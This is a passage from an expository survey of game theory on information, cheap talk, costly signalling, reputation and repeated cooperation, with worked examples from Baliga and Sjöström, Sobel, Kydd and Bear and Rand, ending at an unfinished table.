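Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity*, study a betting game in which one player can sell data to another. Three or more players each bet one unit on the next result in a series of heads and tails, and those who guess right share the pot. All of them have seen a short public record of earlier results, but one has a longer record and can sell part of it to one other player. The seller's minimum price is the payoff she would lose by having a better-informed rival, and the buyer's maximum is the payoff he would gain. They can trade if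 the buyer gains something and the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

The minimum price is sometimes zero or less, so the seller can give her data away at no loss, because the two informed players together exploit the rest. In other cases, informed players compete so fiercely that the least informed players make a profit while the best informed one loses money, which Casaburi and colleagues call a "blessing of ignorance". Deals that would fail in a small market can also succeed in a larger one, where the buyer competes less directly with the seller.

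In the two-state game, the same price rule gives opposite answers depending on whether player 2 knows the state secretly or openly. If he knows it secretly, sharing it would lower his payoff from 3.4 to 2.2, so he would want at least 1.2 in return. Player 1's payoff would rise from 1.4 to 2.2, so she would pay at most 0.8, and they cannot trade. If he knows it openly, sharing raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 2.2. He should then give the information away, and would even pay her to take it, provided she can check that it is genuine.

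Casaburi and colleagues assume that the other bettors do not suspect anyone of knowing more than they do. This is the secret row of the table, and it rules out the reaction that can make information harmful to its owner. Their prices may therefore be too high for markets where everyone can see who has bought what. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (2026) studies competition between sellers. Each seller sets a price per record, each buyer wants to improve its predictions, and prices are in equilibrium when no seller could earn more by changing only its own price.

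The value of information is also hard to calculate. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a single decision maker as the largest factor by which the information could multiply her payoff, over all possible non-negative payoffs. In the paper's version of the used-car example, good and bad cars are equally likely, and a buyer gains if she buys a good car or declines a bad one. An inspection can at most double her payoff, because without one she can still choose the action that suits the more valuable case.

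Berker and colleagues prove that the value of perfect information, in this sense, is always a whole number for a decision maker who forgets nothing. Deciding whether this value reaches a given level is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large problem. The problem becomes easy if the decision maker never has to distinguish more than a few situations at once. Determining the value of being able to remember what one knew earlier is harder still. These results carry over to games, since a decision problem is a one-player game.

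A lone decision maker's factor is never below 1, so she needs to know only the largest possible gain to judge the risk of learning. The definition relies on this guarantee, which does not hold in games. In the two-state game at p = 0.6, for example, openly learning the state cuts a player's payoff to a third.

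## What words and costly gestures can reveal

At p = 0.6, player 1 in the two-state game defects because she knows that player 2 has learned the state but cannot tell which state it is herself. If chance has drawn the stag hunt, he would like to tell her so before they choose. Such a message is *cheap talk*, meaning that it binds nobody and sending it does not reduce the sender's payoff.

### Why both kinds of player say the same thing

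Player 1 has no reason to believe Player 2's message, because he wants her to cooperate in both games. In the stag hunt, both can then get 3, and in the prisoner's dilemma, he can defect and get 4 instead of 1. So in either game he will send whichever message is most likely to make her cooperate. Her probability of a stag hunt stays at 0.6 after she hears it, and she still defects. Theorists call this a *babbling* equilibrium. Every game with cheap talk has one, and in this game the players act the same way in every other equilibrium.

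Promises have the same weakness even when everyone knows that the game is a stag hunt. A player who intends to defect gets 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if not, so she gains by promising to cooperate. Baliga and Sjöström credit this argument to Aumann (1990).

The two relief convoys in the previous section can easily coordinate by talking. A convoy that knows which road is open succeeds only if the other takes the same road, so it has no reason to lie. Cheap talk can reveal something only if speakers who know or want different things also want different reactions from the listener.

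Evidence that nobody can fake does not need this condition. As the previous section showed, both players gain if player 2 can share a report that player 1 can check. He would show it in every stag hunt, so she would conclude from silence that the game was the prisoner's dilemma. But a player may have reasons to hide the evidence whatever it shows. Baliga and Sjöström describe a country that may or may not have acquired powerful weapons. A fearful neighbour would attack if it knew the country was armed, and a greedy one if it knew the country was unarmed. If the country does not know which neighbour it faces, proof of either fact could provoke an attack. Keeping quiet can deter both, provided the chance that the country is armed is high enough to worry the greedy neighbour and low enough to reassure the fearful one.

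### Friends, enemies and the timing of lies

An adviser whose advice can be checked afterwards has something to lose by lying. Sobel (1985) studies a receiver who depends on such an adviser without knowing whether the adviser is a friend, who shares the receiver's interests, or an enemy, whose interests are opposite.

One example has two rounds. In each round, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The adviser sees the state and sends a report, and the receiver chooses a number between 0 and 1. She loses the squared distance between her number and the state, multiplied by that round's stake, and then learns the state. An adviser who is a friend always tells the truth, while an enemy gains whatever the receiver loses.

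If she thinks the report is a lie with probability d, she does best to move a distance d away from it. She then loses d² if the report is true and (1 − d)² if it is false. Once she has caught the adviser lying, she ignores him, chooses 1/2 and loses 0.25 per unit of stake.

Suppose she starts out 80 per cent sure that he is a friend, the first round has a stake of 1 and the second a stake of w. An enemy has two options if she expects the truth in the first round:

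- If he lies at once, he gains 1 in the first round and 0.25w in the second.
- If he tells the truth first and lies second, he gains nothing in the first round and 0.64w in the second, because she hedges by only 0.2.

An enemy does better by waiting until the second round to lie if w, the weight of that round relative to the first, is above about 2.6. When w is 3, every enemy tells the truth in the first round and lies in the second. The receiver then learns nothing about the adviser from an accurate first report, because both kinds of adviser would have made it.

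If w is only 2, the enemies cannot all wait in equilibrium, because if they did, the receiver would believe the first report and an enemy would gain more by lying immediately. Instead, about 23 per cent of them lie in the first round, so a truthful report raises her trust only from 80 to 84 per cent. An enemy gains less from waiting when she trusts him less. If she is initially 60 per cent sure that he is a friend, the second stake has to be about nine times the first before every enemy waits.

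*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applies Sobel's reasoning to politics, where partnerships may last "until someone cashes in". During the Second World War, the Germans gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network. At first they used it to send Moscow accurate and important information, apparently so that Moscow would trust a false report at a critical moment.

An enemy's truthful advice helps the receiver for a while, but only if she can check it and there is a later round worth waiting for. Neither condition holds when two governments talk once before a budget deadline.

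### How talk can prevent an arms race

Even so, one exchange of messages can make peace likely in Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 arms race game. In the earlier example, where the costs of arming are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, only 1 per cent of governments are dominant hawks, yet every government arms if they cannot exchange messages.

Now each government says "hawk" or "dove" before deciding whether to arm. Governments with low arming costs cannot be relied on to say "hawk" while the rest say "dove". A government that heard "hawk" would be inclined to arm in self-defence, so the most aggressive governments would rather say "dove" and catch the other unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if the messages divide governments at a single cost of arming, both governments still arm with certainty.

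Their solution has the most and the least aggressive governments send the same message, while those in between send the other. These are the groups in the example:

| Type | Cost of arming | Share | Message | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.173 | 19% | Dove | Always |
| Fairly tough | 0.173 to 0.209 | 4% | Hawk | Unless the other also says "hawk" |
| Normal | Above 0.209 | 77% | Dove | Only if the other says "hawk" |

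Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, but some care more than others about knowing what the rival will do. A very tough government will arm regardless, so it says "dove" to make its rival less likely to arm. A normal government also says "dove", because it finds arming expensive and would rather risk staying unarmed in the hope of peace.

A fairly tough government would stay unarmed if it were sure the other would too, but it can also arm quite cheaply. Saying "hawk" removes its uncertainty about what the other will do, so it can do the same. If the other also says "hawk", each knows that the other is not a dominant hawk, and neither arms. If the other says "dove", both arm. If the fairly tough government said "dove" instead, it would have to either risk being caught unarmed, as normal governments do, or arm against everyone.

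The fairly tough types also stop the spiral of fear by identifying themselves. After two "dove" messages, each government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is very tough and will arm. That chance is enough to make a government arm if its cost is below 0.2075. But every government with a cost between 0.173 and 0.209 has already said "hawk", so apart from the very tough types, the governments that said "dove" all have costs too high for this fear to make them arm.

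In the example, both governments stay unarmed in 59 per cent of encounters, both arm in 11 per cent, and only one arms in the remaining 30 per cent. If the gain from arming alone falls to a tenth, so that one government in a thousand is a dominant hawk, the probability of peace rises to 82 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this probability approaches 1 as the gain shrinks to zero. If dominant hawks make up more than about 10 per cent of governments in the example, no equilibrium of this form exists.

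The high share of one-sided armament is a drawback of this equilibrium, but some of it is unavoidable. A dominant hawk will never reveal itself, so any talk that sometimes keeps the peace must also leave some peaceful governments exposed. Baliga and Sjöström's historical examples include a sincere "dove" and an insincere one. Britain proposed a pause in battleship building for 1913 and, on their reading, meant it. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, with no intention of complying.

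All types do better in this equilibrium than without talk, but nothing guarantees that they will reach it. The governments could ignore each other's messages and both arm. They could also end up in a second informative equilibrium, where peace holds only about half the time even when dominant hawks are extremely rare. To reach the better equilibrium, they must share a rather odd convention, under which two threats lead to peace but a threat answered by a friendly message leads both to arm.

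### When talk fails about a shared situation

Acharya and Ramsay reach much more pessimistic conclusions when they add talk to their model of the offence-defence balance, in which all countries defect when they cannot talk. They assume that a country always wants the other to cooperate, even if it intends to defect itself. In the notation of the earlier section, this means that W − b (the payoff from defecting against a cooperator in the stag hunt) is larger than w (the payoff when both defect).

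They prove three propositions:

- In the example with a chain of separate states, no amount of talk by either country changes the outcome. Both always defect.
- In the examples with continuous signals, both always defect if only one country can speak, however long its finite list of possible messages.
- If both can speak in those examples, but each has only two messages, cooperation has probability zero in every state as long as b is small enough.

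The proof of the first proposition starts with the lowest signal at which any country cooperates. A country whose signal is one step lower will defect but wants the other country to cooperate, so it sends a message that will get the other to do so. A country at the lowest cooperative signal fears facing this slightly more pessimistic opponent, and therefore cannot use the message it receives to rule that out. The other two proofs are more complicated but rely on the same incentive.

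The third proposition is the weakest. Its proof requires b to be less than a seventh of w, but b is half of w in the two-state game, so the result does not cover that game's payoffs. Acharya and Ramsay say they do not know how far the result extends, or whether a richer exchange of messages could succeed.

They attribute the difference from the 2004 model to how the players' incentives vary. In the arms race, some governments gain a lot from arming and others lose little by taking a risk, so they have reasons to send different messages. In the shared situation, a country with a slightly worse signal has the same payoffs as its neighbour in the chain and differs only in its beliefs. It wants the same reaction from the listener, so it imitates the more optimistic country.

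Talk can still work when players' information is related. In 2002, Sandeep Baliga and Stephen Morris constructed an example in which the players' types are correlated and two messages from one speaker are enough to bring about cooperation. Acharya and Ramsay attribute this to carefully chosen payoffs that give different types different incentives.

They also describe an exception of their own, in which a defector does not gain from the other's cooperation in the stag hunt. With W = 12, w = 8, a = 4 and b = 5, a country that defects in the stag hunt gets 7 if the other cooperates and 8 if the other also defects. A country that expects to defect in that game has no reason to lie about its plan, and talk by one country can make cooperation possible.

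The equilibrium they print for this case needs a correction. It has every country 1 with a poor signal admit that it will defect. But in the prisoner's dilemma a defector still gets 16 against a cooperator and only 8 against a defector, so the most pessimistic countries would rather give a false promise. An equilibrium that does work has a pattern like the one in the arms race. If both signals have errors of up to ξ, country 1 behaves as follows:

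| Country 1's signal | Message | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.14ξ | "I will cooperate" | Defects |
| −0.14ξ to 0.94ξ | "I will defect" | Defects |
| Above 0.94ξ | "I will cooperate" | Cooperates |

Country 2 cooperates if it hears the promise and its own signal is above 0.57ξ. It can trust the promise because, given its own signal, the other country is unlikely to have received a signal low enough to make it lie. Acharya and Ramsay doubt that the exception matters much in practice, since it is hard to think of a country that would rather face an armed rival than a disarmed one.

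### Talk by outsiders

A third party can also affect a conflict by talking, and may want to make it worse. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist to the hawk and dove game in which each player's hostility is private information. The extremist lives in player 1's country and knows how hostile player 1 is. He wants player 1 to play hawk and player 2 to play dove, and everyone knows this. He can only make a public statement.

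In a stag hunt, such a *provocateur* can cause conflict. If player 1 is so hostile that she will play hawk anyway, or so peaceful that she never will, a provocation would only make player 2 more aggressive, so the provocateur keeps quiet. He speaks when player 1 is a coordination type who would play dove if left alone but can be frightened into playing hawk. Player 2 takes the provocation as a sign that she will play hawk, so he plays hawk too unless he is a dominant dove, and because player 1 expects this, she plays hawk.

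The earlier stag hunt example, with hostility evenly spread from −1.2 to 0.4, shows how much harm this can do.

| | No provocateur | Provocateur keeps quiet | Provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays hawk | 67% | 78% | 100% |
| Player 2 plays hawk | 67% | 74% | 87.5% |

Provocations occur in only about 9 per cent of encounters, when player 1's hostility is between −0.88 and −0.74. But silence also does harm, because player 2 infers that player 1 is not one of these fairly peaceful types and is therefore more likely than before to be a determined hawk. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue. Overall, the chance that both players choose dove falls from 11 to 5 per cent.

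Both players would be better off without the provocateur, but neither can gain by being the only one to ignore him. An agreement to ignore him would not be credible, since even a player who meant to attack would propose one. Baliga and Sjöström's examples of provocation include Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which they say helped start the Second Intifada.

In chicken, a provocateur has no such power. A statement that makes player 2 more aggressive makes player 1 more likely to back down, the opposite of what the provocateur wants. He would always choose the calmer statement, so player 2 would learn nothing from it. A *pacifist*, who wants player 1 to play dove, can use this reaction. He holds a peace rally when player 1 would otherwise play hawk but is willing to back down. Player 2 takes the rally as a sign that player 1 will back down and plays hawk, which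 leads player 1 to back down. The pacifist makes player 1 worse off and player 2 better off, and may or may not make peace more likely.

A pacifist cannot influence a stag hunt because he wants both players to choose dove and would send the same calming message whatever he knew about player 1. The provocateur's strategy still works if there is a small chance that player 2 would back down in response to aggression, but not if that chance is large, so a provocateur needs to be fairly sure which kind of game he is interfering in.

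### Gestures that cost something

A government can also show its intentions through its decisions about weapons. In Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), a state's early arms decisions can reveal whether it is greedy or seeks only security.

A build-up should make a neighbour more fearful only if greedy states are more likely to build than security seekers are. Suppose a fifth of states are greedy and always build. If a quarter of security seekers also build, a state that sees its neighbour building should raise its probability that the neighbour is greedy from 20 to 50 per cent:

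0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5

If every security seeker builds out of fear, the probability that the neighbour is greedy stays at 20 per cent, because the build-up reveals nothing. If none does, it rises to 100 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström note that Jervis attributed arms spirals partly to states' failure to understand them. This calculation shows that fear can grow without any error. But a state that underestimates how much it frightens its neighbour will wrongly think that a peaceful neighbour would have had no reason to build, and will infer greed when the cause may be fear.

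Restraint can reassure for the same reason, provided that a greedy state would lose too much by imitating it. Wasting money alone is not enough. In the private-motives version of the two-state game, 60 per cent of players are trustworthy and get 2 from defecting against a cooperator, while the rest are greedy and get 4. Suppose the players agree to cooperate only if both have first burned a certain sum. A trustworthy player would burn up to 1.2 for the chance of cooperation. A greedy player would burn any sum that a trustworthy player would, and as much as 1.8, because being trusted is worth more to someone who plans to defect.

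A gesture works better if it requires a greedy player to pass up an immediate chance to exploit the other. In Kydd's later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), trustworthy states can often distinguish themselves from greedy ones through costly gestures. Splitting the stakes of the same game over two rounds shows how large a gesture has to be. Trustworthy players cooperate in the first round and greedy ones defect. In the second round, players cooperate only if both did so in the first, except that a greedy player who pretended to be trustworthy now defects. The table shows what a player can expect from each course of action.

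| Share of the stakes in the first round | Trustworthy: cooperates first | Trustworthy: defects first | Greedy: pretends | Greedy: defects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.96 | 1.18 | 2.38 | 1.54 |
| 60% | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.96 | 2.08 |
| 90% | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 2.62 |

If the first round carries only 30 per cent of the stakes, a greedy player gains by cooperating in it and defecting later, just as Sobel's enemy tells the truth while little is at stake. At 90 per cent, cooperating in the first round is too risky even for a trustworthy player. First-round cooperation distinguishes trustworthy players from greedy ones only if that round carries between about 56 and 86 per cent of the stakes.

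If t is the share of trustworthy players, the first round must carry at least 3t/(2 + 2t) of the stakes to deter greedy players, but no more than 2t/(2 − t) if trustworthy players are to accept the risk. Both conditions can hold only if t is at least 2/7, or about 29 per cent, whereas cooperation in a single-round game requires two thirds of players to be trustworthy. A large enough first round can make cooperation possible among players who have good reason to distrust each other, although trustworthy players will sometimes lose as a result.

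Acharya and Ramsay suspect that costly signals would often help in their shared situation too, but leave the question open. A country that dismantled some of its weapons would give evidence of its confidence in defence as well as its good intentions. Its neighbour would still have to judge whether a less confident country might have taken the same risk.

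## Repeated encounters and evolved rules of thumb

The players in the two-state game meet only once, so a player who defects loses nothing later. If they expect to meet again, a player who defects in one round can lose the other's cooperation in the next. The players can also learn about the game or about each other from each round.

### Learning by playing

Suppose chance draws the state once and it then stays fixed. After each round there is another with probability δ, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). One strategy is to defect every time. Another, *grim trigger*, is to cooperate until the other player defects and then always defect. The table gives one player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Each is the total over all rounds multiplied by 1 − δ, as in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, to make it comparable with a single-round payoff.

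| Own plan | Other's plan | One round only | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Grim trigger | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | Grim trigger | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Grim trigger | Always defect | −1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When δ is at least 1/3, grim trigger is a best reply to itself, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma has the structure of a stag hunt. Cooperation is then an equilibrium in both states, whatever the players know about the state, so it can survive when one of them is openly told which state they are in. Constant defection remains an equilibrium, but when δ is at least 0.6, grim trigger is risk-dominant even in the prisoner's dilemma.

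Players learn very little from the payoffs in this example. In both states, mutual cooperation yields 3, mutual defection yields 1, and cooperating with a defector yields −1. A player learns the state only by defecting against a cooperator, which yields 2 in one state and 4 in the other, so two people can cooperate for years without finding out which game they are in. Against a machine that always cooperates, defecting to learn the state lowers the expected payoff by 0.2 in the first round and raises it by 0.4 in every later one, so it is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/3. Against grim trigger the knowledge is useless, because the other player will defect from then on and defecting is the best reply in both states.

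A player can learn more about the game from the other player's actions than from payoffs. Suppose player 2 knows the state, p is 0.6, and δ lies between 1/7 and 1/3. Player 2 then cooperates in the stag hunt and defects from the first round in the prisoner's dilemma. Player 1 expects 1.4 in the first round if she cooperates, compared with 1.6 if she defects. But if she cooperates and he does too, she knows that they are in the stag hunt, and both get 3 instead of 1 in every later round. If he defects, she defects from then on, so her loss is limited to the first round. In the prisoner's dilemma, he has no reason to mislead her by cooperating, since he would lose 1 immediately for a less than one-third chance of gaining 3 in the next round.

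Some types of partner take longer to recognise than others. In the simulations of *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator plays varied games with the same partner and updates its beliefs about the partner's motives. It often recognises a selfish partner after a few interactions. It takes longer to tell an unconditional altruist from another Bayesian Reciprocator, because both cooperate at first.

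### A small doubt in a long game

All this assumes that the players don't know in advance which round will be the last. If two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 1,000 times, both will defect in round 1,000. Nobody can then reward or punish what happens in round 999, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that this reasoning can fail if a player has even a small doubt about the other.

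Suppose each player gives a probability ε to the other being someone who likes to cooperate and follows grim trigger to the end. Everyone else has ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs. A player who defects first reveals that she is ordinary, and both defect from then on. With n rounds left, defecting now therefore earns her at most 4 + (n − 1). If she cooperates until the other defects, she gets 3n from a partner who likes to cooperate. An ordinary partner can do her most harm by defecting immediately, which leaves her with −1 + (n − 1). Cooperating is certain to be better if

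3εn + (1 − ε)(n − 2) ≥ n + 3

which means that n is at least 5/(2ε) − 1. With a doubt of 5 per cent, ordinary players cooperate as long as 49 or more rounds remain, so in a game of 1,000 rounds they cooperate in at least the first 952. With a doubt of 1 per cent, they need 249 remaining rounds.

In the best-known case that Kreps and his co-authors analysed, simplified here, one player may be committed to *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last action. They proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the game's length.

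Neither player has to like cooperation for this to work. Two ordinary players will cooperate for most of the game because each gains by being mistaken for a friendly type, much as the enemy in Sobel's model tells the truth while the stakes are low. A small chance of meeting a friendly type sustains cooperation here, just as a small chance of meeting a hostile one set off the arms race in Baliga and Sjöström's model. But the friendly type has to be prepared to retaliate. If the only other possibility were a player who cooperates *whatever happens*, ordinary players would defect throughout, since such a partner never punishes anyone.

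### One meeting or many?

Players may not know whether they will meet again. A traveller who helps a stranger far from home will probably never see the stranger again, but might. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) studied how natural selection would shape agents who have to guess whether they will meet again.

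A one-shot encounter is a conflict state, and a repeated one is an aligned state with much larger stakes. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, and the partner plays tit-for-tat. An agent who cooperates in a one-shot encounter, thinking it will be repeated, loses 1. An agent who makes the opposite mistake and defects throughout a repeated encounter gets 3 once but forgoes the 2 per round from mutual cooperation, for a net loss of 17 over ten rounds or 7 over five. Cooperating is therefore the better bet if the chance of repetition is above 1/18 (about 6 per cent) for ten rounds, or above 12.5 per cent for five.

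In the simulations, each generation had 500 agents in pairs. Some pairs met once and others repeatedly. Each agent saw a number that tended to be higher in repeated encounters, and then either played tit-for-tat or defected in every round. Agents reproduced in proportion to their earnings, and each run lasted 10,000 generations.

In the first set of 3,000 simulations, agents calculated the probability of repetition correctly by Bayes' rule and formed a belief about which kind of encounter was more likely. Selection could change only what they did with the belief. The first generation almost never cooperated when it believed that an encounter was one-shot. With half of all encounters repeated, these were some of the results:

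| Chance that a "one-shot" belief is wrong | Average length of repeated encounters | Cooperation by agents who believe the encounter is one-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

In the second set, agents always acted on their beliefs, but selection could change how much evidence they needed before believing that an encounter was one-shot. They evolved to need a lot of evidence. In a typical case, they cooperated in about 60 per cent of one-shot encounters and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones. This is close to the best possible response, since the thresholds above imply figures of 66 and 0.8 per cent with ten rounds and a cooperative partner.

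Delton and colleagues conclude that people's generosity towards strangers in anonymous experiments could be a by-product of selection for reciprocity, with no need for a separate explanation such as competition between groups. They do not say that reciprocity is the only force behind human cooperation.

The argument depends on how much an agent loses by mistaking a repeated encounter for a one-shot one, and that loss depends on the few strategies available. The simulated agents could not defect in the first round and then start cooperating if a second one arrived. With a tit-for-tat partner, who would retaliate once and then resume cooperation, this strategy would reduce the loss from 17 to about 2, and cooperating from the start would be better only if the chance of repetition were above one third. Delton and colleagues also repeated their simulations with grim trigger in place of tit-for-tat,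 and with accidental defections, and the agents still evolved to cooperate in one-shot encounters. A grim trigger partner never forgives a defection, so waiting a round to cooperate would forfeit all the later gains from cooperation. The simulation result is therefore most convincing for social settings in which a bad first impression is hard to repair.

### Paying to find out which game it is

Delton's agents get their evidence without time or effort. In a model Adam Bear and David Rand proposed in 2016, agents can find out which game they are playing only by putting in time and effort. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) restates and extends that model.

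With probability p an encounter is a coordination game, and otherwise it is a prisoner's dilemma, which Bear and Rand call a social dilemma. Cooperating costs c and gives the other player b. These are the payoffs with b = 4 and c = 1, the values in their main example:

| Own action | Coordination game, other cooperates | Coordination game, other defects | Dilemma, other cooperates | Dilemma, other defects |
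|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Defect | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The coordination game represents encounters with future consequences, such as repeated meetings or meetings that affect a player's reputation. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) derives the game's payoffs from an infinitely repeated dilemma between tit-for-tat players and constant defectors. When a tit-for-tat player meets a constant defector, the exploitation lasts only one round, so both players' average payoff is zero.

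Each agent has a default response, which Bear and Rand call intuition and which is the same in both games. Before acting, the agent can give up some of its payoff to find out which game it is in and choose accordingly, which they call deliberation. The amount it must give up varies at random, because thinking is harder when a person is hurried or busy, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum, here 1. Each agent also has a threshold T, the most it will give up. It deliberates if the amount is T or less and uses its default response otherwise.

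Consider a population in which everyone cooperates by default and defects only after discovering a dilemma. Finding out is useful to an agent only in a dilemma, where it saves the cost of cooperating. The most an agent should pay is therefore

T = c(1 − p)

An agent that decides it isn't worth finding out which game it is in must choose without knowing. Cooperating gains it b − c in the coordination game and loses it c in the dilemma, so cooperating is the better default if p(b − c) is at least (1 − p)c. That simplifies to p ≥ c/b, or p ≥ 0.25 with these numbers. Bear and Rand use the term *dual-process cooperators* for agents that cooperate by default but find out which game they are in when it is worthwhile.

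For every p, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone defects by default and never gives up any payoff to find out which game they are playing. Among such *intuitive defectors*, knowing which game it is has no value, because cooperating with a defector never raises a player's payoff. When both strategies are equilibria, Bear and Rand assume that selection favours the risk-dominant one. With these payoffs, selection then favours dual-process cooperators when p is above about 0.30.

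| Probability of the coordination game | Favoured strategy | Encounters in which agents find out | Cooperation in dilemmas | Cooperation in coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Intuitive defector | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | Dual-process cooperator | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.6 | Dual-process cooperator | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.8 | Dual-process cooperator | 20% | 80% | 100% |

Agents cooperate more often in dilemmas when dilemmas are rarer, because checking for one is less worthwhile. Bear and Rand apply this to workplaces in *When Deliberation Isn't Smart*. In a firm that usually rewards teamwork, colleagues may sometimes help each other even when nobody is watching, because they stop checking whether anyone is.

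In this model, thinking can only reduce cooperation. Agents who find out which game they are in either keep cooperating, as they would have done anyway, or switch to defecting. Bear and Rand found that selection never favours agents who defect by default but cooperate when they discover they are in a coordination game.

### When finding out leads to cooperation

Jagau and van Veelen (2017), in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation*, replied that selection can favour that type, the *dual-process defector*. The disagreement depends on the assumption that all payoff losses from deliberating, up to the maximum, are equally likely. According to an abstract of Jagau's talk in Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam* (2016), dual-process defectors can succeed if the distribution is instead hump-shaped, such as the normal distribution.

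The shape of the distribution matters because default defectors depend on each other's thinking. If such an agent discovers a coordination game and cooperates, it gains only if its partner has discovered the same thing. When a share F of the population finds out, finding out is worth

p(b − c)F

to each agent, or 0.6F at p = 0.2 with the payoffs above. If prices are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only a share 0.6F of agents will face a price that low. So if everybody finds out at first, 60 per cent will still think it worth paying, then 36 per cent, then 22 per cent, until nobody does. At p above 1/3, the share would grow instead of shrinking, but agents would then do better to cooperate by default.

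In another case, p is still 0.2, but finding out which game is being played lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2 in nine encounters out of ten and by 1 in the tenth. If 90 per cent of agents find out, the knowledge is worth 0.54. That is more than 0.2 and less than 1, so exactly 90 per cent continue to find out. When finding out would lower their payoff by 1, agents defect instead, because cooperating would be a waste in four encounters out of five. These agents also earn more than intuitive defectors in a population split evenly between the two, so they meet Bear and Rand's test for what selection favours. They cooperate in 90 per cent of coordination games and never in dilemmas, and they cooperate only after deliberating.

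A dual-process cooperator doesn't depend on others in this way. Its partners already cooperate by default in coordination games, so it gains c(1 − p) by thinking, however many others think. This is why Bear and Rand's strategy survives when the effort of thinking is evenly distributed and the dual-process defector does not. Mosleh and Rand accept that the dual-process defector can succeed under other distributions. The theory alone therefore does not predict whether thinking makes people more selfish. That depends on what people do by default and on how the effort of thinking varies from one occasion to the next, both of which have to be established by experiment.

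Jagau and van Veelen relax two more assumptions. If agents can adjust their behaviour during a repeated game, there are "waiting" equilibria, in which nobody deliberates to find out whether the game is repeated because a second round will reveal it anyway. If agents can see whether their partner deliberates, they may choose not to, as governments might choose not to investigate if they could inspect each other's laboratories.

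Bear and colleagues relax the assumptions about how accurate each kind of thinking is. Suppose b = 4, c = 1 and deliberation misidentifies the game 10 per cent of the time. A dual-process cooperator then risks losing 3 by mistakenly defecting in a coordination game, but can save at most 1 by defecting in a dilemma. Once p is above 0.75, agents stop deliberating and always cooperate. Like Delton's agents, they accept the mistake that loses less to avoid the one that loses more.

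If instead the default response can use cues and is right 75 per cent of the time, selection favours another strategy for intermediate values of p. Agents with this strategy cooperate by default when the encounter looks like a coordination game and defect by default otherwise. Deliberation can make them cooperate more by correcting a mistaken first impression. But when coordination games are common enough, selection favours agents who ignore the cues and cooperate by default in every encounter, even though the cues are informative and take no effort to use.

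Who meets whom also affects the outcome. Mosleh and Rand let agents interact only with their neighbours in a network and imitate the successful ones. When each agent has few neighbours, cooperators form clusters and mostly meet each other. Default cooperation then evolves at lower values of p, and agents give up less of their payoff to find out which game they are in.

Agents who can never find out which game they are playing are in effect playing an average of the possible games. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) mixes a prisoner's dilemma at random with a game in which cooperating is always best. Agents who can tell the games apart adopt the strategy that selection favours in each. Agents who respond only to each other's behaviour cooperate under the same condition as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, except that the costs and benefits depend on how often each game occurs.

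### When the state depends on past play

In the games discussed so far, chance determines the state and the players cannot change it. In other games, the players' actions affect the state. For example, fishing crews who take too much this year will face a poorer fishery next year. Kleshnina and colleagues (2023) studied repeated games of this second kind and compared populations that know the current state with populations that do not.

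Two players meet for infinitely many rounds. In each round, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 1.8 in the rich state or 1.3 in the poor one. Both states are therefore prisoner's dilemmas, and only repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. The next state depends on the current one and on how many players cooperated. Players remember only the last round. An uninformed player must respond the same way in both states and has 16 possible strategies, while an informed player has 256. Players occasionally make errors, and they tend to imitate others who earn more. A positive "value of information" here means that information makes the population cooperate more often in the long run, whereas in the earlier section on rational players it meant a higher equilibrium payoff.

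In one game, any defection in the rich state leads to the poor state for one round, after which the rich state returns whatever the players do. Informed populations learned to cooperate, while uninformed ones mostly defected. The best hope for sustaining cooperation among uninformed players is a strategy called *win-stay, lose-shift*, which cooperates only if both players did the same thing in the last round. After a single defection, both players defect once and then resume cooperation. This punishment is too short to deter defection, because a defector gets 1.8 and then 0, while two rounds of cooperation would have yielded a total of 1.6.

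Informed players can make the punishment longer by continuing to defect when the rich state returns and cooperating again only when they are next in the poor state. The first two columns below compare these strategies, and the third is for the next example.

| | One-round timeout, uninformed | One-round timeout, informed | Return requires a cooperator, uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
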